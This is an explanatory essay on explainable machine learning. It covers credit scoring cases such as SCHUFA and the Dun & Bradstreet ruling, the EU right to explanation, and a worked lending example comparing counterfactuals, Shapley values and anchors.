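# What it means to explain a trained model, and why no single formula does it

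## What is a trained model, and why is its formula not an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning concerned with making the output of computer models understandable to people. Researchers were pursuing this aim before the field had its name. In the early 1970s they wrote MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, which could list the hand-written rules behind each diagnosis. For much of today's predictive software, developers instead write a procedure that fits a mathematical function to past examples, so there are no such rules to list. A bank or a hospital then applies the fitted function to new people. The developers can print the function in full, but the people it affects, and often the developers themselves, cannot tell from the printout why it gives the results it does.

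### Fitting a function to data

Supervised learning is the most common kind of machine learning and the only kind needed here. It starts from records of past cases, the training data. Each record contains a number of inputs, called features, and the outcome to predict, called the target. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of patients in critical care, where age and existing illnesses are features and death or survival is the target. A learning algorithm searches for a function that turns a case's features into a good guess at its target. The fitted function, written f, is the model.

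A very small one comes from Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. They took a dataset of school grades, marked from 0 to 20, and predicted each student's grade in mathematics from the grade in Portuguese:

predicted maths grade = 0.80 + 0.77 × Portuguese grade

The numbers 0.80 and 0.77 are the model's parameters, which the algorithm can adjust. For a student with 10 in Portuguese, the model predicts 8.5. If that student scored 11, the prediction was off by 2.5, and the squared error is 6.25. A rule for scoring errors, like this one, is called a loss. The algorithm picks the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training data. The developers then test the model on cases they held back, because a function can fit old cases closely and still do badly on new ones.

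Suppose three students have the same Portuguese grade and score 8, 10 and 12 in maths. The model has to give all three the same prediction. Predicting 10 gives an average squared error of (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7, while predicting 9 gives (1 + 1 + 9) / 3, or about 3.7. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average among cases that share the same features, which statisticians call the conditional average or conditional expectation. A model fitted well with squared error therefore approximates this property of the data, and Freiesleben and colleagues build their case for learning about the world from models on that fact. They add that a model that predicts poorly is a poor basis for such learning, and they call their own straight-line model crude.

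### The model, the data and the world

Someone who asks why a model made a particular prediction may be asking about the model, the data behind it, or the real process that produced the data. An answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

The German credit bureau SCHUFA awards up to 94 points for the time a person has lived at their current address, with the minimum for seven months or less and the maximum for twenty years or more. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), includes a complaint from a man who asked what his flat had to do with his finances. If he was asking about the model, there is an exact answer, which is up to 94 points on a scale that, according to SCHUFA, runs from 100 to 999. If he was asking about the data, SCHUFA points to statistics in which people who moved recently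 run into payment difficulties more often. But he was probably asking about the world, and whether moving house makes people miss payments or job losses and divorces cause both. Neither the points nor the statistic can answer that. Someone who stays put to protect their score may gain points without becoming any more likely to pay a bill, and vzbv did find consumers who felt pushed to weigh ordinary decisions, such as changing provider, by their effect on the score.

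Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that in this field "explanation" means an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can meaningfully interpret even the model's behaviour without knowing how the features in its training data are related, because the same parameter can gather useful information when features are unrelated and cancel out noise when they are related. That seems right if the question is why a feature is in the model at all, but too strong if the question is only what f would return for a different input, since f is enough to answer that.

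### A complete description that nobody can read

A reader can understand much of the grades model from its formula. The 0.77 means that students with one more point in Portuguese have, on average, about 0.77 more in maths. Freiesleben and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91 for this figure. They call this kind of model "elementwise representational", meaning that each of its parts stands for something in the world.

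The parts of a neural network generally do not have a clear meaning on their own. A network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the outcome on to other units. What one weight contributes depends on many others. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every prediction the same.

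Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can follow those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights. These weights and the elementary operations are in one sense a complete description of the network, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how it tells a cat from a dog.

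They argued that some skills cannot be compressed. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knew a compact way to judge a position in the board game Go, and the networks that play it well hold the game's complexity in their weights. Recognising photographs seems closer to Go. They reported that researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that the shrunken networks were no more readable than the originals. They concluded that, for the time being, people would do better to study how a network learns than what it has learned.

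*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) disputes this. It grants that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network, but holds that some description should be shorter than a list of all the weights and activity values. This is surely true, but a shorter description can still be too long to understand, as 100,000 numbers would be even though they are far fewer than several million. Researchers have since managed, to some degree, to pick out patterns of activity inside large networks that correspond to recognisable concepts. The two sides differ mostly over how much a description may leave out. Lillicrap and Kording have in mind one from which an engineer could build a working system without training it, while most people who want an explanation would settle for much less.

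An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. European law gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an expert appointed by an Austrian court thought that this had to include the mathematical formula. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, and suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. However, the Austrian court also wanted to check that the company's account was accurate, and a formula is very useful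 for checking a score, even to someone who learns little else from it.

### Secret models and complicated ones

A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings are either hidden or too complex to follow. Rudin defines the term this way, and Pedreschi (2018) gives the same two causes in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*. Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), adds that readers may lack the technical training. The distinction between these causes matters because publishing a model removes only the secrecy.

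American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Its owner keeps the calculation, which draws on more than 130 factors, secret. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well. She is a committed advocate of simple models, and her result concerns one task with a modest amount of tabular data, but it suggests that good predictions on this task don't require an unreadable model. Secrecy also has a legal remedy, at least in Europe. According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its ruling on credit assessments requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

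Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the opposite case because its parameters are public. Moonshot AI says there are 2.8 trillion of them, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), reported in July that anyone could download them. A person reading one parameter per second, without sleep, would need nearly 89,000 years to read them all.

SCHUFA's new score is the sum of published points for twelve criteria, and SCHUFA says people can calculate it themselves without statistical expertise. Even so, between March and May 2026 vzbv collected complaints from people who could not tell why their rating had dropped. One said the old system had raised his rating and the new one cut it sharply a day later. Advisers wrote up these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common the problem is. They do show a limit of publishing a formula,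 because explaining why a rating fell when one system replaced another requires comparing the two models, and the points table describes only the new one.

### A lending model small enough to check

An invented model will make it possible to compare explanation methods exactly. A lender scores applicants on three features, each with two values:

- Income, x1, is high (+1) or low (−1).
- Contract, x2, is permanent (+1) or temporary (−1).
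- Postcode, x3, is one of two districts, +1 or −1.

Half of the applicants have each value of each feature. Postcode matches income for 90% of applicants: most high earners live in district +1 and most low earners in district −1. Contract is independent of the other two features. The score is

f = 50 + 10·x1 + 20·x1·x2

and the lender approves anyone who scores above 50. Postcode does not occur in the formula, so changing it never changes a score. That leaves four possible scores, each held by a quarter of the applicants.

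| Income | Contract | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Permanent | 80 | Approved |
| High | Temporary | 40 | Refused |
| Low | Permanent | 20 | Refused |
| Low | Temporary | 60 | Approved |

No sensible lender would want a temporary contract to help low earners, as it does here, but this odd pattern is useful because it makes differences between methods large enough to see. The example has a model and a population of applicants, but no facts yet about the world, such as whether anyone repays.

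A few terms will recur, and the table is enough to define them.

Two features **interact** when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Going from low to high income changes the score by 80 − 20 = +60 with a permanent contract and by 40 − 60 = −20 with a temporary one. Without an interaction, the two differences would be equal.

**Dependence** is a relation between the features themselves, regardless of how the model computes its output. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 live in district +1, and 450 of those 500 (90%) have a high income, against 50% of all applicants. Income and postcode are therefore dependent even though they do not interact in f, while income and contract are independent but do interact.

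The **average** score over all applicants is (80 + 40 + 20 + 60) / 4 = 50. A **conditional average** covers only applicants who share some feature. Among those with high income, it is (80 + 40) / 2 = 60.

The **variance** measures how widely the scores spread around their average. It is the mean squared distance from 50, which is (30² + 10² + 30² + 10²) / 4 = 500. **R²** is a common measure of how closely a simpler rule reproduces the model's scores. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the rule's mean squared error to the variance. A rule with a mean squared error of 125 would have an R² of 1 − 125/500 = 0.75. A perfect copy gets 1, and a rule that gives everybody 50 gets 0.

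This model is public and short, but its formula is still a poor guide to what each feature does. For these applicants, the lender could also write the score as 30 + 10·x1 + 20·|x1 + x2|, where the bars mean "ignore the minus sign". A small neural network could compute it in that form, with one unit for positive sums and one for negative sums. The lender could also write 70 + 10·x1 − 20·|x1 − x2|. All three formulas give 80, 40, 20 and 60, but the constant is 50, 30 or 70 depending on the notation, and only the original has a visible product of income and contract. A reader who treated each term as a reason would explain the same decisions in three different ways.

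Suppose an applicant has a high income, a temporary contract and a home in district +1. Her score is 50 + 10 − 20 = 40, and the lender refuses her. Income enters that sum twice, once by itself and once multiplied by contract, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the −20 to attribute to income. The methods in the following sections give different answers about the part income played, and each is correct because each makes the question precise in a different way.

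## What do people want when they ask for an explanation?

The applicant with a high income and a temporary contract scored 40, and the lender refused her. Several people might ask why, and an answer that satisfied one could be useless to another.

A developer wants to find faults in the model, which requires looking at many cases, especially those where the model behaves unexpectedly. Explaining this one refusal helps little, because "a permanent contract would have raised her score from 40 to 80" is true and sounds sensible. The developer finds the fault only by looking at other applicants and seeing that, for low earners, a permanent contract lowers the score from 60 to 20.

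A regulator wants to check the model against a rule, and the result depends on the rule. If lenders may not use postcode, this model passes, since changing the postcode never changes a score. If lenders must approve the same share of applicants in both districts, it also passes, because half of the high earners and half of the low earners get a loan. If the two districts must have equal average scores, it fails. High earners average 60 and low earners 40, so district +1, where 90% are high earners, averages 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58, and district −1 averages 42. A lender that gave better interest rates for higher scores would charge district −1 more, even without using postcodes.

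The applicant may want to contest the decision or to get a different one next time. To contest it, she needs the data the lender used, in case someone recorded her contract wrongly, and a way to check that the lender's account is true. To get a different result, she needs to know which changes would produce one and which of those she could make. A permanent contract would give her 80 and a low income would give her 60, so either would get her the loan. The fact that earning less would have helped is a very good ground for complaint, though it isn't useful as advice.

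An economist may want to know whether temporary contracts cause people to miss more payments. The four scores can't show this, and even with an accurate model of repayment, the economist would need further assumptions to draw causal conclusions from its predictions.

### An aim without a definition

Researchers published explanation methods long before they agreed on which of these purposes the methods should serve. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what that meant, while researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability ranged from trust to causal knowledge to fair decisions. He also doubted the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted features, are always easier to understand than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of features, or with features that engineers have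 heavily transformed, may be no easier to follow.

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), observed that researchers tended to assume they would know interpretability when they saw it. They proposed that people need explanations when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its errors do little harm and engineers have tested it thoroughly. A lender can measure repayment, but if it also wants to avoid unfairness and cannot list every form that might take, it has to look at how the model reaches its scores. This proposal explains the developer's need better than the applicant's. A rejected applicant could still reasonably ask why the lender turned her down, even if it had specified and tested everything it wanted.

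Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Any ML Model?*, object to an argument they find throughout the field. Its proponents say that a model lacks some property, such as interpretability, offer an algorithm to supply it, and expect trust to follow. But people also trust a technical system because of its past performance or the reputation of whoever vouches for it, so an explanation may not be necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because the person who hears it may not be convinced. One could add that a good explanation should sometimes reduce trust, as it would for a developer who discovered how the lending model treats low earners.

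### Seven questions about a spam filter

Renftle and colleagues suggest starting from what users ask. They imagine Alice, whose spam filter S has marked a message M as spam. In slightly simplified form, she has seven questions:

1. Why did S classify M as spam?
2. How does S tell spam from other email?
3. What separates the two groups of emails in the training data?
4. How does S work?
5. Does S work like another filter she once used?
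6. If she thinks M is harmless, why does S disagree?
7. What makes an email spam in the first place?

They then argue by elimination that current methods answer only question 2. Question 7 is about the world, while explanation methods describe models. Questions 1 and 4 depend on how the developers made the filter, including their training data and choice of function, which explanation methods ignore. Questions 5 and 6 have trivial answers, because two complex models made separately almost never compute the same function, and neither will match Alice's judgement. Researchers can answer question 3 by training simple models directly on the data, as they did long before explainable AI existed, or by deriving simple functions from S, which amounts to answering question 2. That leaves question 2, which in general terms is how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people can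 interpret.

That task has two difficulties. The first is approximation, since a simpler function S usually reproduces the model less faithfully. The second is translating the inputs of S into terms people understand. Anyone could understand S if its only input equaled 1 when an email contains the word "money". If the input were a number that a statistical procedure computed from the whole text, it might track the word "money", but nobody would know without investigating, and it might track nothing that people have a word for.

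The elimination is weakest at question 1. Renftle and colleagues answer it by pointing to the method, data and design decisions that produced S. The same factors also contribute to S letting other emails through, so citing them cannot show Alice what was different about M. It might show her why the filter has the rule it has, which is another reasonable question. The published version, *What do algorithms explain?* (2024), accepts that question 1 could be a request for a counterfactual, meaning a small change to M, such as a few different words, that would make S classify it differently. Methods for finding such changes exist, but the paper rules the question out because these methods ignore how developers created the model.

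A footnote in the 2022 version offers the possible defence that counterfactuals count as simplified models because they can approximate the model near one case. This defence depends on stretching the claim. "With a permanent contract, you would have scored 80" gives the exact value of f for one other input, not an approximation, and nobody could use it to predict a third applicant's score.

Renftle and colleagues' treatment of questions 5 and 6 also has a gap. They argue that separately made models will have different parameters and therefore compute different functions, although they note elsewhere that different parameters can represent the same function, as the three formulas for the lending score do. Their conclusion is probably right in practice for large models, but a person who asks whether two models work alike usually wants more than "no". The people who complained to vzbv about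 the new SCHUFA score already knew that it differed from the old one, and wanted to know which of their circumstances had made the difference. An applicant who suspects that her district counted against her can get a definite answer too. When someone changes the postcode in her file and runs the model again, the score is still 40.

So existing methods answer more than one question. But a method that examines only the finished model still cannot show why its developers ended up with that model, or what spam is.

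### What would count as explaining the refusal

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what counts as an explanation, and machine learning researchers have borrowed from several of their accounts.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises that include at least one general law. The lender can come close to this. Its general premises are the formula and the rule that only scores above 50 lead to approval. The particular facts are a high income and a temporary contract. Together, these imply a score of 40 and therefore a refusal. The deduction falls short only because the formula is a policy the lender could change, not a law of nature.

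A deduction can be valid and still include irrelevant premises. Every high earner with a temporary contract in district +1 gets a refusal, and this applicant is one of them, so her refusal follows. The argument is sound, but a reader could wrongly infer from it that her district mattered. The philosopher Wesley Salmon made the same point with a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. That outcome follows from a true generalisation about people who take the pills, although the pills have nothing to do with it.

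In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and held that such a question always involves a contrast, even if the speaker doesn't mention it. When a loan applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", she might mean "when you approved my colleague, who earns as much as I do but has a permanent contract?" Then the answer is that her own contract is temporary. Or she might mean "when you approved my neighbour, who also has a temporary contract but earns more?" Then the answer is her income. Both answers are correct, but a lender that doesn't know whom she has in mind may answer a question she didn't ask. Tim Miller's survey of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), brought this idea to a wide audience in computer science. He concluded that people mostly want to know why one thing happened rather than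 another, and seldom want the full list of causes.

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), required an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed under an intervention, meaning a change to one factor that does not disturb the others by some separate route. Switching the contract to permanent while leaving income alone raises the score from 40 to 80. Switching the district leaves it at 40, so this account excludes the postcode, which the deduction allowed. This standard is hard to meet in medicine or economics, where people can rarely change one thing at a time. It is much easier to meet for a trained model, because anyone who can run the model can change any input and see what happens.

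But changing the lender's file differs from changing the applicant's life. Suppose the only permanent job she can find pays badly. If she takes it, both features change, and her score falls to 20. David Watson, in *Conceptual Challenges for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), argues that most explanation methods leave it unclear whether they are meant to describe the model or the process behind the data. The statement "a permanent contract would get you the loan" is ambiguous in this way, because it is true of the file but may be false of what would happen if she took a permanent job.

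### Explanations as statistics

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) propose setting aside the debate over what counts as an "explanation". They argue that an explanation method summarizes a function, just as a mean summarizes a large set of data in one number. The method takes the function f, usually with a population of cases and sometimes one particular case, and returns a number or a short list of numbers, which they call a statistic of a function.

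The definition is deliberately broad. For the lending model, such statistics include the average score of 50, the 16-point gap between the districts, and the 40 points that a permanent contract would add for the refused applicant. The model's error rate would be another if the example included outcomes. These numbers don't necessarily explain anything. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an "interpretation" when it makes an intuitive idea precise and the link between the two is clear.

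Nobody can strictly prove such a link, because the intuitive idea has no formal definition, but Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue for it. The first is to show that several independent definitions of the idea are equivalent. In the 1930s, for example, mathematicians found that quite different definitions of what a procedure can compute all described the same functions. The second is to list the properties that any good definition should have and show that only one candidate has them all.

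Counterfactuals pass the test, in their view, because they answer the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" A common version looks for the case closest to the given one that gets a different decision. In the lending example, the refused applicant has two such cases, one with a permanent contract and one with a low income, each a single change away. The question is clear, but it has two answers and gives no basis for a program to return only one of them.

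Methods that score how important each feature was to a prediction draw much harsher criticism. The objection is that they are all supposed to measure importance but give very different results for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. This is a sound argument against the word "importance", but each method could still measure something well defined. The mean and the median of a set of incomes often differ a great deal, and both are useful because people know what each one measures. By analogy, a method that scores features needs a precise statement of what its scores mean, but it doesn't have to agree with other methods.

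Misreadings are common even where such a statement exists. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a hypothesis is true, but trained scientists regularly mistake it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues list similar errors about models, such as taking a score of zero for a protected characteristic as proof that a model is fair. They advise calculating the quantity one cares about whenever a measure of it exists. For a regulator concerned with average scores in the two districts, that means calculating the averages, 58 and 42, rather than inferring the gap from a general-purpose explanation. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that any single statistic will capture something as broad as trust.

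Bordt and colleagues say the main opposing view is that explanations of models should resemble those people give of their own behaviour. Miller's survey is the best-known source for this view. He found that besides looking for contrasts, people pick one or two causes out of many, prefer causes to probabilities, and explain in conversation, taking into account what the listener already believes. Supporters of this view can point out that nearly everyone knows how to use such an explanation and ask a follow-up question, while few loan applicants can read a table of statistics.

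Bordt and colleagues reply that the resemblance between the two kinds of explanation is superficial, and that most explanation methods are technical tools for people with training. The lending example gives them some support. A human loan officer asked about the refusal would probably say "your contract is temporary", because people expect that kind of reason. The answer is true and would satisfy many applicants, but it sounds so normal that it would leave the model's strangest feature hidden.

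The two views conflict less than they seem to, since one is mostly about what to calculate and the other about what to tell people. Bordt and colleagues themselves say that counterfactuals need no special training to understand. But the order matters. A lender that first calculates what each change would do, and then chooses which results to mention, can give a short answer that is also correct. If it starts by choosing what sounds natural, it may never find out about the low earners.

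### What European law requires

European law supports the applicant's purpose when a machine makes the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to contest certain decisions made by a computer without human involvement. In the Dun & Bradstreet case of February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that a person who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, so the law must give her "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result.

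This is why handing over a complex formula is not enough. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. The word "actually" mattered in this case because Dun & Bradstreet had sent the customer a score that suggested very good credit, but the phone company had received a poor assessment of her. Dun & Bradstreet had also told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Court held that, if the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

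The Austrian court's expert had asked for the formula, the value the company had assigned to the customer on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the calculation. Such a list contains other people's data, and if a company objects on that ground, a supervisory authority or court decides how much the customer may see, as with trade secrets. The ruling thus treats understanding a decision and verifying it as separate, and someone other than the customer may do the verifying.

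As an alternative, the Court suggested saying how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, but the judges did not specify which changes a company must report. The invented lender could give its applicant a clear and truthful answer that mentioned the permanent contract but not the low income, and so left out her best argument.

A second right comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain "high-risk" systems, including some cases where a human makes the final decision. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the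 decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that the Court's reading of "explanation" also applies to Article 86 because the wording and purpose are so similar. BEUC campaigned for the article and has an interest in a generous reading. It wants explanations to reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight, and a counterfactual could not do that. It also points out that Article 86 applies only where the GDPR does not already provide the right.

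It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But a month earlier, EU lawmakers signed an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, that postponed much of the chapter on high-risk systems. They left Article 86 unchanged but delayed the rules that classify systems for credit scoring and similar uses as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A refused applicant could argue today that the right exists, and a lender could answer that no system yet counts as high-risk. Even after that date, the Act will apply to private operators of older high-risk systems only if the design of those systems changes significantly, so a lender that does not change its existing model significantly may have no duty under Article 86.

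## How does explaining a whole model differ from explaining one prediction?

The refused applicant's legal rights concern one decision, while a developer looking for faults needs statements that cover many applicants. Researchers call an explanation global if it describes a model's behaviour over a whole population, and local if it concerns one case. For methods that score features, Haufe and colleagues describe a global score as a property of the model only, and a local score as one that also depends on the case. A global method would give age the same importance for every patient in critical care, while a local method would score it separately for each.

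A global score usually depends on the population too. If postcode matched income for 70% of applicants instead of 90%, the gap in average score between the two districts would shrink from 16 points to 8, even though the model would be the same. An explanation can also cover a region, meaning all cases that meet some condition. For example, "Every high earner with a temporary contract scores 40" covers a quarter of the applicants.

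### Two meanings of "local"

A local explanation may be about why the applicant scored 40 or how her score would change if her details were different. These two questions can have conflicting answers, even though they sound alike.

To explain why she scored 40, many methods compare her score with a baseline, such as the average of 50, and divide the difference of −10 among her features. One of them, the Shapley value, assigns all of the −10 to her contract and nothing to her income. Another way to explain the score is to change one feature at a time and see how it moves. Changing only her income to low would raise her score to 60 and reverse the decision. Both calculations are correct, so a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that her income made no difference.

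*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for even mildly rich classes of models, certain feature-attribution scores alone can't guarantee that a user will beat random guessing about how the model responds to changed inputs. The result covers methods whose scores add up to the gap between the output and a baseline, and which treat each feature on its own when the model has no interactions. SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, is one of them. Stronger assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm can help, as can access to the model.

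The word "local" also doesn't indicate how much of the model a method examines. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gradient, the slope of the model at one point, depends only on an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the case being explained. SHAP values are local only in the sense that they concern one case, because they also depend on the model's output for distant cases that share a feature value with it.

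### Why neither level gives the other

A statement about a model's average behaviour can be false of every individual. Here the average score is 50, but no applicant scores 50. A permanent contract adds 40 points for high earners and subtracts 40 for low earners, so its average effect is zero even though it changes every applicant's score. A global statement applies to each person if it holds without exception, as "changing the postcode never changes a score" does. For complicated models, though, most of the available global statements are averages.

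One could also explain the whole model by writing a local statement for every possible case. The list would be short for the lending model, which has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles. A model with 30 yes/no features has 1,073,741,824 profiles, so its list would be complete but too long for anyone to read.

Günther and colleagues asked when a reader can learn anything about a model's other predictions from a local explanation, which covers only one. The reader starts with a class of models she considers possible, such as all decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes/no questions. The prediction for her own case rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, on a random sample of other cases, there is some chance that the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of predictions that was possible before. This is a weak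 requirement, because even a tiny chance of ruling out a single pattern is enough.

Popular methods still fail it when the reader can't put a limit on the model's complexity. Gradients fail for differentiable functions in general, because a function can have any slope at one point and bend away immediately afterwards. SHAP values fail for trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate any finite number of other cases in tiny regions and give them any output without changing the SHAP values for her case. Günther and colleagues also show that the problem remains if the reader gets several explanations.

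The same methods become informative once the reader knows a limit on how fast the slope can change or how deep the tree can be. Every real tree has a finite depth, so in practice an explanation should come with a statement of how complex the model is. Even then, the explanation may reveal very little about the next applicant, because the standard for counting as informative is so low.

### Anchors: local rules with a stated reach

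Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed attaching to each local explanation a statement of where it applies. An anchor is a rule built from some of the case's own feature values, chosen so that other cases that satisfy it nearly always get the same prediction. For a case x, a rule A and a randomly drawn case z, with f standing here for the decision:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

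coverage(A) = probability that z satisfies A

The user sets a minimum precision, which was 95% in their examples, and the algorithm looks for the rule with the largest coverage that reaches it. These are some candidates for the refused applicant, counted over all applicants:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 50% | 50% |
| Temporary contract | 50% | 50% |
| District +1 | 50% | 50% |
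| Temporary contract and district +1 | 25% | 90% |
| High income and temporary contract | 25% | 100% |
| All three conditions | 22.5% | 100% |

The best anchor is "high income and temporary contract: refused". It applies to a quarter of applicants and has no exceptions.

A simple search adds one condition at a time and keeps the most precise rule. Here precision can't guide the first choice, because each condition alone leaves it at 50%, the same as with no rule. If the search happened to start with the district, it could not drop that condition later and would end with all three. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid most such dead ends by keeping ten candidate rules at each step. They also estimate precision from samples, since checking every case is impossible for a large model.

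The rule about temporary contracts in district +1 is 90% precise even though the model does not use the postcode, because 90% of the people in that district are high earners. A lender that required only 90% precision could truthfully give out a rule that names the district. This precision depends on how the other cases are sampled. In their experiments on tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the features in the rule and took the others from a random row of the data. Doing that here would break the link between district and income and lower the rule's precision to 50%.

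One study tested anchors on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw explanations of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases, but only when they felt very confident. On a dataset about income, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they answered. Students who had seen one explanation from LIME, which approximates a model near one case by a weighted sum, were right 68% of the time. However, the anchor group answered for only 43% of cases, while the LIME group answered for 89%. After two explanations, the LIME group was slightly more accurate, at 90% compared with 87% for the anchor group. The study was small and its results varied between tasks, but it suggests that anchors help people recognise when they do not know what a model will do.

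An anchor may apply to only a small share of cases. In tests with simulated users, anchors covered about 28% of cases on average for a model of loan repayment, but about 1% for a neural network that predicted re-arrest. For a person close to the boundary between two predictions, the algorithm needed nine conditions, including age, race and occupation, so the anchor did little more than describe that person.

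Anchors with precision below 100% also have a smaller version of the problem with averages, because a person who satisfies the rule cannot tell whether she is an exception. Günther and colleagues prove that such anchors are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, since the exceptions could be anywhere in the region the rule covers. Anchors with perfect precision are informative for the same trees.

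### Putting many local explanations together

Another approach is to compute a local explanation for each person and plot all the explanations. *Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality* uses TreeExplainer, an algorithm that Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2020. TreeExplainer calculates exact Shapley values for each person when the model is made of many decision trees.

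The usual plot has one row per feature and one dot per case. In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease*, each dot is a hospital stay, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. A dot further to the right means the feature raised the predicted risk of death. Acute respiratory failure was associated with higher predicted risk. Several other illnesses and administrative details had mixed effects, which the researchers attributed to interactions and correlated features.

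In such a plot of the lending model, the dots for contract would lie at +10 and −10, with permanent contracts on both sides. A viewer would see that a permanent contract helps some people and hurts others, which an average would hide. But that row would not show that the direction of the effect depends on income.

Researchers often reduce the plot further by averaging the absolute values plotted for each feature. Income and contract would then both get 10, and postcode would get 0. This ranking is correct about postcode, but it loses the interaction and the direction of every effect.

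Scientists also use these rankings to discard features with low scores. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can go wrong even when the score is exactly zero. They built a two-feature model for data that lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, yet the output clearly depends on it. SHAP combines feature values from different cases, so it also runs the model on points off the ring, and they chose the outputs there to make the contributions cancel. They needed an optimisation program to find such a model, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

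To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is then zero for every possible combination, the model does not depend on that feature, and that a small average score limits how much removing the feature can matter. However, the shuffled table includes combinations that no real person has, and a feature may get a high score only because of them.

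Another option is to show people a few well-chosen explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues pick the anchors that together cover as many cases as possible. On their re-arrest data, one randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten selected ones covered about half. In the lending example, four anchors cover everyone, one for each combination of income and contract. Someone who saw only the two for high earners would learn that permanent contracts lead to approval and temporary ones to refusal, and might well assume the same for low earners. Choosing by coverage also favours common cases, but a developer looking for faults often needs to see rare ones.

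### Which level is easier to compute?

Some exact explanations take too long to compute, and whether a local or a global explanation is easier depends on the type of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) classifies several questions about single predictions by how quickly the computing time grows with the size of the model. It counts a question as tractable if an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square of the model's size. For the questions marked "hard" below, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

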